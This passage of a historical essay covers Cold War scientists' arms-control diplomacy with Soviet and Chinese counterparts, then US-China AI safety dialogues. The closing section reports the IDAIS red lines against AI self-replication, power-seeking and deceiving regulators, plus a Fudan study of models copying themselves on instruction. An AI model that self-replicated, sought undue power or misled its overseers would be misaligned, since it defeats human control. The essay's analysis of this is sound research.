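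This is the clearest case in the Cold War of scientists changing what a government did. Khrushchev had haggled over three inspections a year, but Gorbachev let Americans run instruments beside his main test site while their own government went on testing. The case is weaker evidence that scientists changed what a leader feared, because Gorbachev had stopped the tests before the Americans arrived. He needed their help to answer the charge of cheating, not to learn that testing was dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, between the Virginia meeting and the Moscow workshop. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, thought the accident had probably influenced Gorbachev's decision to extend the moratorium and support the seismic project.

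The moratorium failed in its immediate aim, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. Von Hippel observed that the public response was far weaker than in 1958, perhaps because tests had moved underground and no longer spread fallout. He thought the stations had probably had more political effect than the moratorium, because they showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on Soviet soil before a missile treaty required it.

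### Star Wars and the missile cuts

Velikhov, an expert on high-power lasers, chaired an official commission of scientists, officers and arms makers that reviewed SDI and concluded that prototypes of the beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. His own committee also reviewed SDI, working with American critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin, who explained the weak points of the various proposals, including how easy it would be to attack large laser stations in orbit. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would defeat SDI with cheaper countermeasures rather than build its own version. After the committee published its analysis as a book in 1986, angry citizens wrote to demand that the authorities prosecute the scientists for revealing how the country would defeat SDI.

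Gorbachev used much the same argument. In an interview in *Time* in September 1985 he called missile defence "sheer fantasy" and said it could set off an arms race in every kind of weapon. But on 15 July, two months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved two large missile defence research programmes of its own, one on ground-based defences and one on defences and anti-satellite weapons in space. They were meant to give the country the technical base for a multi-layered defence by 1995, without committing it to build one. Podvig reconstructed the decision in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the arms industry at Party headquarters.

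Podvig found that the scientists' scepticism had not stopped the industry. The ministries that drew up arms programmes did not normally consider whether new defences might be destabilising, so that fear played essentially no part. The official reviews may have helped the industry make its case, since they recommended more research on beam weapons. Velikhov was already advising Gorbachev at the time, but Gorbachev either had not yet accepted the scientists' view or was not ready to impose it on the arms makers.

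| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 1985 | Soviet leaders approve research to match SDI |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails because Reagan will not limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asks for faster work on countermeasures |
| February 1987 | Officials cancel the weapon experiments on a Soviet laser spacecraft. Gorbachev offers a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without limits on SDI |
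| 15 May 1987 | The spacecraft flies but fails to reach orbit. Work on the project stops by September |
| July 1987 | Two programmes of countermeasures go to the Defence Council |
| December 1987 | Gorbachev and Reagan sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had made all missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. He dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles four months later, and the INF Treaty eliminated more than 2,600 of them. He kept it for long-range missiles until 1989.

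Sakharov argued openly for dropping it. Gorbachev had let him return to Moscow in December 1986, and in February 1987 Sakharov told a scientists' forum that Velikhov had organised that SDI would collapse under its own weight. He said the Soviet Union should take the deep cuts in missiles while Reagan was willing to make them. Stone had made the same case when he and von Hippel visited Sakharov before the forum, and Sakharov had replied that he already planned to say so.

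The KGB had bugged the flat. Its head, Viktor Chebrikov, sent Gorbachev a transcript of parts of the conversation, and von Hippel obtained a copy after the Soviet Union collapsed. The transcript shows that a private conversation among scientists reached the top of the Soviet state, and nobody has found a similar record for the ABM Treaty. Somebody, presumably Gorbachev, underlined parts of it. Most of the underlined passages were plain facts about the balance of forces, so they do not show that the argument about SDI persuaded him. He may have wanted material for debates with his colleagues.

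Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, also sent him a memo the same month urging him to separate the two issues. SDI looked less threatening by then, because Congress had confined it to research and rejected the administration's attempt to interpret the ABM Treaty more loosely. Podvig gives most weight to the countermeasures, which were specific and relatively cheap and gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with cuts. The leadership approved them only after Gorbachev had made his offer in February, though the Politburo had asked for them in October and some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier.

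Velikhov's committee had been saying since 1984 that countermeasures would be enough against SDI. The committee probably helped Gorbachev see that he could ignore SDI, but Soviet missile designers could have told him the same thing, and in 1987 they did. Some of the strongest evidence for the scientists' account comes from people who opposed their policies. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, claimed in his memoirs that Shevardnadze had been ready as early as December 1987 to separate the issue of long-range missiles from SDI as well. Akhromeev and the deputy foreign minister, Georgii Kornienko, insisted that the Americans give up missile defences first. Their dispute with Shevardnadze shows that the Soviet leadership could have kept the old policy.

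Velikhov also used openness to answer American charges about Soviet missile defences. In 1987 he had Cochran bring members of Congress and journalists to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar the following year. In 1989 Americans inspected lasers that the Pentagon had portrayed as a missile defence installation. An expert from an American weapons laboratory who later saw the photographs exclaimed, "Toys!" Paul Nitze, Reagan's former arms control adviser, suggested in his memoirs that Moscow had accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than the Americans would. Evangelista replied that the Soviet side had asked for no visits in return for access to Krasnoyarsk or the laser sites.

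### The biological weapons programme

Other leading Soviet scientists used their access to promote weapons. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young molecular biologist who became a vice-president of the academy in 1974, argued to the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of biological weapon and that the Soviet Union was falling behind in the science. Such work could also bring money to a field that had suffered badly under Stalin. The Soviet Union had just signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Around 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories and factories disguised as civilian research. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

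Ovchinnikov and Velikhov were both eminent, well-travelled vice-presidents of the academy who could get a technical argument to the Soviet leadership. But Ovchinnikov presented a new science as an opportunity and a race. Many Soviet officials also believed that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections that might have corrected this belief.

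Contacts between scientists did not expose the programme either. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and Pugwash participant who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their account plausible. He went to Sverdlovsk with a team after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they published proof that the anthrax had come from the plant. Western governments learned of the programme's real size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. A scientist who speaks for his government can mislead an honest foreign colleague, especially one who trusts him.

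The biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev while he was signing treaties on missiles. This is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which science taught the Soviet leadership to fear weapons that could harm everybody, since an epidemic can cross borders just as smoke from a nuclear war can. What the leaders heard about a new weapon depended partly on which academicians had access to them and what those academicians wanted.

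### Who or what changed Soviet policy

Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, called Velikhov the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. Of the four who signed the tribute, Sagdeev was Velikhov's former deputy and the others were his foreign partners. They knew what happened better than most, but they were also judging work they had taken part in.

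The political scientist Evangelista made the fullest scholarly case for the scientists' influence, in a 1995 article and in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argued that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. He interviewed Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kornienko, read the memoirs of officials on both sides of the argument, and worked in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Some of the documents need careful reading, such as a 1972 report in which Millionshchikov described fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista singled it out as particularly valuable in a later review with colleagues, but Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had good reason to make the conferences sound useful.

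Evangelista also found that the Soviet system affected how scientists gained influence. Few people can reach the leader of a centralised state, but a leader who accepts an argument can act on it quickly. Outsiders find allies more easily in a decentralised state, but those allies then have to win over everybody else. Suppose Soviet scientists have a 10% chance of reaching the leader, who acts on their advice 80% of the time. Their overall chance of success is 8%. Suppose American scientists have a 90% chance of finding a sponsor in Congress, but then need the House, the Senate and the president, each of whom agrees half the time. Their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. If a friend of the Soviet scientists becomes the leader's adviser and guarantees them a hearing, their chance rises to 80%. A guaranteed sponsor would raise the American scientists' chance to only 12.5%.

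Scholars tend to study the years when Velikhov had access to Gorbachev, which makes such networks look more powerful than they usually are. Ovchinnikov's success also fits the argument, because a centralised state could adopt a bad idea as quickly as a good one, with no newspaper or parliament to object.

Another political scientist, Jeff Checkel, emphasised timing. He traced much of Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign policy to researchers at a Moscow institute for the world economy, some of whom had held similar views in the 1960s. Soviet institutions had kept those ideas from the leadership. The ideas mattered in the 1980s because foreign policy was in crisis, a new leader was looking for alternatives, and well-placed people, including Yakovlev, were ready to promote them. Checkel used the researchers' writings and interviews to compare the ideas with policy over three decades. On his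 account, foreign scientists were a less important source of ideas, since Soviet experts had many of their own.

Von Hippel's account of a plan to restructure armies in Europe supports Checkel on this point. At the forum in February 1987, von Hippel told Gorbachev about West European proposals for forces that could stop an invasion but not launch one. Kokoshin, who already favoured the idea, had urged him in the car to say more about it and helped him draft the sentences. That October, von Hippel and three West Europeans wrote to Gorbachev proposing that both sides cut tanks and other offensive weapons to equal levels. Gorbachev replied that this was very close to his own view, and in December 1988 he announced the withdrawal of 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A Soviet reformer could use a foreign visitor to put his own argument to the leader with the authority of world science behind it,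 so the visitor had real influence but owed part of it to the reformer.

The strongest challenge to all these accounts is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the Cold War. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argued that material pressure influenced Soviet policy much more than scholars had thought, and that the new ideas were largely a product of it. They pointed to a decline that began earlier and went deeper than previously assumed, the rising cost of being cut off from international production, and an empire far too expensive for the Soviet economy. In their account, reformers came to their views partly because they saw the system failing, and sceptics accepted those views because the economic trends were undeniable. Brooks and Wohlforth also cited evidence that many Soviet conservatives fought particular concessions, such as giving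 up a certain missile, but accepted Gorbachev's picture of the crisis and had no general alternative to offer.

Robert English, a historian of Soviet reform, replied that decline had been necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that most of the leadership had been content to muddle through for years, and that the reformers acted from conviction. Brooks and Wohlforth answered in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002) that they had never called retrenchment inevitable, only much more likely than the alternatives. This is a sensible defence, but it limits what the theory can explain. The economy was already in trouble in July 1985, when Gorbachev's government approved an expensive programme to match SDI. Economic pressure explains why the government later cut its commitments, but not why it let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, which saved no money.

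Each side can quote Gorbachev in its support. English agreed with Brooks and Wohlforth that stressing economic necessity was Gorbachev's best way to persuade sceptics in the Politburo, so his speeches to them, if anything, exaggerate how much it mattered. When he addressed foreign audiences, as in his 1987 book *Perestroika* or the interview about nuclear winter, he had reason to stress morality and the survival of humanity. He may have believed both arguments, but his statements cannot show which mattered more, because he adapted his reasons to his audience.

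Brooks and Wohlforth explain the general retreat from the arms race better than Evangelista does, but he better explains some of the forms it took, especially the seismic stations and the tours of the radar and lasers. Without Velikhov, a poorer Soviet Union would probably still have sought weapons cuts, but it might have done so later and more secretly, and Western governments might not have trusted the offer.

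### Reagan, Congress and the protesters

The same network had much less effect on the Reagan administration. Von Hippel judged the Soviet committee's direct impact on the American debate over SDI "negligible". It had an indirect effect, because Gorbachev's decision not to build a rival system weakened the argument of Americans who said the Soviet Union would deploy one first if the United States held back. The administration never joined the testing moratorium, and Reagan never agreed to limit SDI.

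Mass protest did more. In the early 1980s a large movement demanded that both countries freeze their nuclear arsenals. Reagan's officials had wanted to modernise American weapons before negotiating, but Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concluded that the movement pushed them into talks sooner than they had intended. Neither government adopted the freeze. Protesters could put arms control on the agenda but had little say over the details once negotiations began. Ruth Adams, who had helped to run the first Pugwash conference, told Spencer that Randall Forsberg, the movement's founder, had an enormous impact in the United States. Adams said it was quite different from the impact of Pugwash, which always worked through official negotiators.

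The protests may also have affected Moscow. Von Hippel believes that Gorbachev's circle had thought the arms industry ran the United States, and took the freeze movement as a sign that somebody there might respond to concessions. If he is right, the protests made American restraint seem more likely to Soviet leaders, which the scientists' private talks were also supposed to do.

Reagan also dreaded nuclear war. Knopf cites some evidence that the freeze movement brought out anti-nuclear leanings in him. In October 1983 he watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Rivals have rarely stated a shared perception of threat so plainly, and the two leaders reached this statement through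 an official meeting. They still disagreed completely about the remedy, because Reagan thought a missile shield would remove the danger and Gorbachev thought it would make the danger worse.

Congress was easier for scientists to reach. Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House, which later passed a resolution calling for a one-year mutual halt to testing if Moscow accepted inspections on its territory. The administration resisted, as did the George H. W. Bush administration. American officials also handled the seismic project inconsistently. Evangelista notes that permission to export sensitive equipment came fairly easily, while visiting Soviet scientists had trouble getting visas, because junior officials in different offices each followed their own rules.

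The scientists' American allies finally won in October 1992, when Bush signed a spending bill that halted American nuclear tests and limited any later ones. The law allowed up to 15 more tests by September 1996, to correct faults in existing warheads, and none after that unless another country tested. The following year, after hearing from von Hippel and other physicists, the Clinton administration decided it did not need the 15 tests.

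By then scientists in Moscow were losing influence. As Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics after 1989, Velikhov and his colleagues could campaign more freely, but so could their opponents. Military officers in the new parliament argued for more nuclear tests, and American supporters of missile defence began to find partners among Russian weapons designers. A mass movement in Kazakhstan won a promise to close the test site there but did not affect American testing. Velikhov joked about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington, with or without visas, to demonstrate at the White House.

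## 1957 to 1999: China's scientists in nuclear arms control exchanges

Zhou Peiyuan, a physicist with a doctorate from Caltech, was the only Chinese participant at the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Premier Zhou Enlai briefed him in person before he left. At the conferences he talked freely, with no team of minders or interpreters, and got to know foreigners such as Leo Szilard. Afterwards he reported confidentially to the Foreign Ministry on the people he had met.

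*China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* (Barrett, 2018) uses newly opened Chinese archives to show how closely the Communist Party managed Chinese scientists' trips to the conferences. High-ranking officials helped choose the scientists, shape their message and set their aims. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners and display China's solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have hoped to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration. Jerome Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser, met Zhou Peiyuan at the Moscow conference that year.

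The Party could also handle a scientist's correspondence for him. In 1955 Russell and Joliot-Curie each wrote to the geologist Li Siguang about the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. According to Wu's (2023) review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, Foreign Ministry officials held numerous meetings, consulted Zhou Enlai's office and drafted replies in Li's name. Li was ill and took no part in the discussions, and Russell never got an answer.

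The historian John Krige, writing in the review forum by Evangelista and colleagues, thought Barrett's article too hostile. He argued that Western participants also served national strategies, and that Barrett had no evidence that they were fooled about China's plans for a bomb. Krige has a point, but American officials did not write Wiesner's letters for him. Barrett's book allows the Chinese scientists a little more independence than the article does, since a man alone at a foreign conference could decide how to conduct a conversation and, to some extent, how to report it.

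Scholars give two dates for China's departure from Pugwash. Krige's summary of the article dates it to 1964, when China's first nuclear test meant it could no longer hide its programme. The chapter on Pugwash in *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* dates it to the Moscow conference of 1960. If China left in 1960, the test cannot have been the immediate cause. The growing quarrel with Moscow is a better explanation, since it removed one of the Party's reasons for attending.

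By 1963 a Chinese weapons scientist was advising his government against arms control. Zhou Enlai had asked Zhu Guangya, the technical organiser of the bomb project, to assess the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In a report called "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu argued that the two superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China still had to do its first tests in the air. He concluded that the treaty's main purpose was to keep China from getting the bomb. Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, notes that Kennedy did hope the treaty would somehow have that effect. Zhu had studied in the United States until 1950 but had held no arms control talks with Americans, and he still read their motive fairly well. He recommended that China learn to test underground as fast as it could.

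### How the Americans found a partner

Contact resumed after President Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972. That May, with Zhou Enlai's permission, the Federation of American Scientists sent what its director, Jeremy Stone, called the first scientific delegation to China in more than two decades. Until Washington recognised the People's Republic in 1979, Beijing preferred to deal with private American groups. Recognition of Taiwan had disrupted science before. According to Barrett, China withdrew from the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme, in the summer of 1957 because Taiwan had joined.

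The Cultural Revolution had left Chinese science a decade or more behind, and the government wanted American physicists to lecture on computers and particle physics. Wiesner and Richard Garwin visited in 1974 and Wolfgang Panofsky in 1976. Panofsky, who directed Stanford's particle accelerator, later became the official adviser on a collider China was building in Beijing. He also chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), a US National Academy of Sciences group that had been meeting Soviet academicians since 1981.

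When Panofsky proposed similar talks with China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was a civilian body and not the right partner. He tried again through personal contacts, and on 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts in Beijing. The only other American in the room was a student taking notes. Panofsky had written in his diary that the list of possible participants was "somewhat frightening". It included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of its nuclear tests.

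The first question was where CISAC got its budget. Panofsky said it came from private foundations and accumulated funds. Somebody asked whether its advice influenced the government, and he replied, "we can't be certain". The Chinese participants pointed out that their country had no such organisation. One remarked that scientists who took government money for the talks would not be speaking independently. Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine during the meeting, but none of his hosts directly questioned any part of Chinese policy.

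Zhu Guangya, who would decide whether the talks continued, stayed away. The physicist T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, had gone to the United States with Zhu in 1946, and he arranged a lunch for Zhu and Panofsky the next day. Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. Lee also wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, a senior figure in the weapons programme, to vouch for Panofsky.

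Lee's introduction got Panofsky a hearing, but the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had to approve the dialogue. Zhu kept it under close control. During the first formal meeting, in October 1988, the Chinese scientists reported to him every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say the next day. The Americans also consulted their government, spending a day in Washington beforehand with the State Department and others. The US ambassador, Winston Lord, advised Panofsky on how to keep prepared papers from taking up all the time.

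### What the two groups learned

The October meeting covered weapons in space, limits on tests, deep cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear weapons in Asia. The Chinese proposals put most of the burden on the superpowers. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found them fairly idealistic and short on numbers.

In a more useful technical exchange, Hu Side, of China's main weapons design institute, explained why he saw little value in a treaty that banned only tests above a certain size. The hard part of designing a hydrogen bomb is the primary, the fission device that sets off the rest. It usually yields less than 10 kilotons, so designers could still test it under a 10-kiloton limit. He wanted the superpowers to cut their tests to between one and three a year instead.

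At the May meeting, a Chinese participant had favoured giving each nuclear state a quota of tests, because China needed some to check that its weapons worked. When Panofsky mentioned this to Lord and his staff at the American embassy, they had never heard of the idea.

Private hints could also raise false hopes. In October some Chinese participants told the Americans that Beijing had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks, but China did not join the strategic arms reduction talks in the 1990s. Gill and Medeiros record in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China's official terms had become vaguer. In the early 1980s it required the superpowers to cut their arsenals by 50%, but by 1988 it called for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions.

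The American academy interrupted its exchanges after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and the meetings lapsed until October 1991, when they resumed at Irvine, California. Zhu led the Chinese delegation, making his first visit to the United States since 1950. Also in 1991, he became chairman of the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to CISAC. All the group's members were government employees, although it later met under the name of an ostensibly private peace association. Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations.

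At Irvine, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons, and that states should keep them only to deter others from using them. Wang calls this remarkable from a man who had spent his career building the bomb. But his position was close to China's official pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so it is weak evidence that the Americans had changed his mind. A paper Zhu co-wrote in 1992 is better evidence. In it, he argued that a new kind of weapon usually starts another round of the arms race, and that scientists should tell leaders when countermeasures would make such a weapon pointless. American opponents of missile defence had been saying much the same since the 1960s.

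### Training specialists

Zhu made arms control physics a branch of applied physics in China and had students trained in it. Huang Zuwei, a missile specialist who joined the October talks, helped start similar work among aerospace engineers. By the end of the 1990s, Chinese institutions that had previously only built weapons employed people whose careers depended on arms control.

Younger specialists also met foreigners at seminars run by ISODARCO, a school on disarmament that Italian members of Pugwash founded in 1966. The Nautilus Institute's *Sixth ISODARCO-Beijing Seminar on Arms Control* gives the programme of a meeting in autumn 1998. Huang spoke on weapons in space, and other sessions dealt with export controls and Japanese plutonium. The listed papers include one by a speaker from Livermore on practice inspections that Americans and Chinese had carried out together under the test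 ban treaty.

Training made Chinese negotiators better informed, but it did not commit them to restraint. Zhu and his colleagues used what they knew of foreign arms control to advise on building weapons as well as limiting them. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping overruled the weapons programme and stopped atmospheric tests. The scientists concluded that foreign politics could suddenly change their government's policy, and that the United States, having nearly reached the limits of weapons design, would soon push for a complete test ban. They persuaded the Chinese government to speed up underground testing. In 1992, when the United States moved towards a complete ban, they persuaded the Chinese government to speed up testing again to perfect a neutron bomb and smaller warheads.

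Better information can also work against restraint, because a government that becomes more confident that a ban is coming has a reason to arm before it takes effect. Zhu made his forecast two years before he met Panofsky, so it did not come from the Americans at the meetings, but regular contact with them would have helped him keep it up to date.

### Why China signed the test ban

China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. According to Gill and Medeiros, this was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities.

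The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston offers the most careful account of how contact with foreigners might produce such a decision. Johnston, in *Social States*, studied China in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000, looking for cooperation that material power interests could not explain. He distinguishes three processes:

- Mimicking, in which newcomers copy what others do because it is the easiest way to get by in an unfamiliar institution.
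- Social influence, in which officials conform to win approval or avoid disgrace, without necessarily changing their private opinion.
- Persuasion, in which they come to believe that the policy is right.

Material reward, such as loans or relief from sanctions in return for signing an agreement, is separate from all three. The difference should show when conditions change. An official who complied for money loses his reason to comply when the money stops, one who fears disgrace has less reason to comply when nobody is watching, and one who was persuaded would defend the policy at home even when it was unpopular. All of them may give the same speech in Geneva, so private statements and timing are the most important evidence.

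The table sets the main explanations against the record of the negotiations.

| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Chinese weapons experts come to favour a ban | The military scientists had deep reservations to the end |
| Social influence | China gives way once it stands alone | After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing |
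| Material reward | China responds to money | Japan froze grants in 1995. China went on testing, and Japan restored the grants after it signed |
| Finished test series | China stops as soon as it has the data it needs | The moratorium came hours after the last test |

The record best supports the explanations that China stopped nuclear testing to protect its image and because it had finished its test series. China said in its announcement that it was responding partly to the appeal of the "vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states", which it had long claimed to champion. President Jiang Zemin replied publicly to protests in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, near the Chinese test site. Some analysts thought Beijing had called off a test in autumn 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid, but the sums at risk were mostly loans, which Japan never cut.

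The two best explanations are compatible. China had less to lose by signing the treaty once it had finished its tests, but that does not explain why it accepted a permanent limit on improving an arsenal much smaller than the American one. Concern for its image can explain that. Johnston treats the test ban mainly as a case of social influence, so his view is closer to Gill and Medeiros's than it would seem from a simple contrast between learning and pressure.

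Garwin counted China's signature among the important achievements of the academies' meetings. His claim is open to doubt, because he was CISAC's longest-serving member and because the military scientists had reservations even though Zhu's group came largely from their institutions. The meetings may still have helped by producing experts who could tell the leadership what China would give up under the treaty and how inspectors would enforce it. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) points out that officials of the two governments had also been discussing arms control since the early 1980s, so scientists were not the only channel.

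China wanted the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts for digging canals. CISAC cited American and Soviet failures to argue that they were not worthwhile. China eventually dropped the demand, and Panofsky believed that the meetings had probably helped. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had resisted CISAC's argument, changed his mind but insisted that he had worked out for himself that the pollution would be unacceptable. Without fuller access to Chinese archives, Wang could not determine whether the meetings had influenced China's decision.

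### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

The academies' talks also led to practical cooperation. According to Garwin, the two groups convened the first meeting between Chinese and American nuclear laboratory and forensic experts, which helped start the US-China Lab-to-Lab Program in the 1990s. The program's flagship project aimed to protect nuclear material from theft. The American weapons laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software, and worked with Chinese institutes to demonstrate how to guard and account for the material.

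In 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed many of them, dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. The laboratory programme ended amid the controversy in 1999.

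The suspicion had some basis, because China's leading participants were weapons designers who reported to the men who ran the weapons programme. But a project to secure plutonium and uranium served American interests whether or not spies had been at work elsewhere, and ending it did not recover any stolen design.

The academies' dialogue survived, and its members published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2008. It was probably less vulnerable because it involved only discussion and had private American funding, whereas the laboratories needed government staff, equipment and export permits. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* still lists it as in progress.

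Such an exchange needs permission from both governments, which grant it in different ways. In Beijing one high-level decision opened the talks, much as Evangelista would expect of a centralised state. In Washington the State Department and the ambassador encouraged the scientists, but their support could not protect the laboratories from Congress. If each government independently had a 10% chance of closing a channel in any year, the channel would have only a 12% chance of lasting ten years without a break, compared with 35% if only one government could close it. In practice, governments tend to close channels when relations are bad, which is when leaders most need to know what the other side fears.

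Resentment can also outlast the crisis. Chinese and American experts cooperated again under President Obama, and in 2017 they helped remove enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana. Wang cites a 2017 report in *Science* that Beijing would not go further without an apology for the Cox Report and an acknowledgement that past cooperation had been legal. Congress refused. Another unofficial dialogue on nuclear weapons lost its American government funding in 2019. CGSR, a research centre at Livermore, attributes this to falling Chinese participation and American frustration that Beijing would not agree to official talks.

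## 2019 to 2026: what Western and Chinese AI researchers have agreed

In 2019, as an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese nuclear experts was losing its funding, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing started one on artificial intelligence in national security, also unofficial. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits these talks with helping to prepare a meeting between the two governments in May 2024.

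AI companies took part in separate talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of the North American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023.

That October, four computer scientists convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company.

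| | Brookings and Tsinghua | Geneva | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Since 2019 | July and October 2023 | Five meetings, 2023 to 2026 |
| Participants | Policy and security experts | Company staff and Chinese academics | Mostly computer scientists, with governance experts and some company staff |
| Subject | AI in national security | AI risks and safety research | Extreme AI risks |
| Privacy | Private | Secret until the press reported them | Private talks, public statements |
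| Output | Some publications, including a 2026 report on non-state actors | None published | A signed statement after each meeting |
| Access to governments | Helped prepare official talks | Officials knew of the meetings, according to people who attended | Participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai |

The Geneva meetings included people with first-hand knowledge of the newest American systems, but produced no text showing what the participants agreed. IDAIS has left the fullest record. Some of its participants also joined the Brookings talks, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua security centre and signed three of the first four IDAIS statements. The organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, mentions policymakers at the Venice meeting and sessions with senior officials in China, but no session with senior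 American officials.

### Oxford and Beijing

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their designers intended could destabilise institutions.

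They offered almost no evidence, beyond the observation that users could easily get round developers' safety filters, but their demands were large. They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres, require independent audits and set red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They also wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

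In the English version of the statement, the signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in the Chinese version they believed that it will. Chinese and American officials who read the statement in their own languages would have formed different ideas of how sure the scientists were.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, drew up a list of red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, and the signatories said they would add to them. No AI system should:

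1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
5. be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

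Some of these lines forbid an ability and others forbid an act. A regulator can test for an ability before a system is released, but may see a forbidden act only after the harm is done. However, a ban on an ability can cover too much, because a system that is very good at finding software faults can help to repair them or to exploit them. The signatories also did not say when an increase in power becomes undue.

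In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the Beijing statement's red line on self-replication. They gave two openly available models the tools to operate a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine out of ten. The paper's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, overstates the result, since the models were following instructions from people who had set up the computers for them. But the experiment turned the red line into something that laboratories in either country could measure. Pan signed the second IDAIS statement after Beijing.

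The signatories in Beijing wanted international audits of each country's AI rules, and access to world markets for countries that passed. They also wanted to require developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They cited the Cold War as grounds for hope, saying that coordination by scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", though this claim is easier to defend for the governments than for the scientists.

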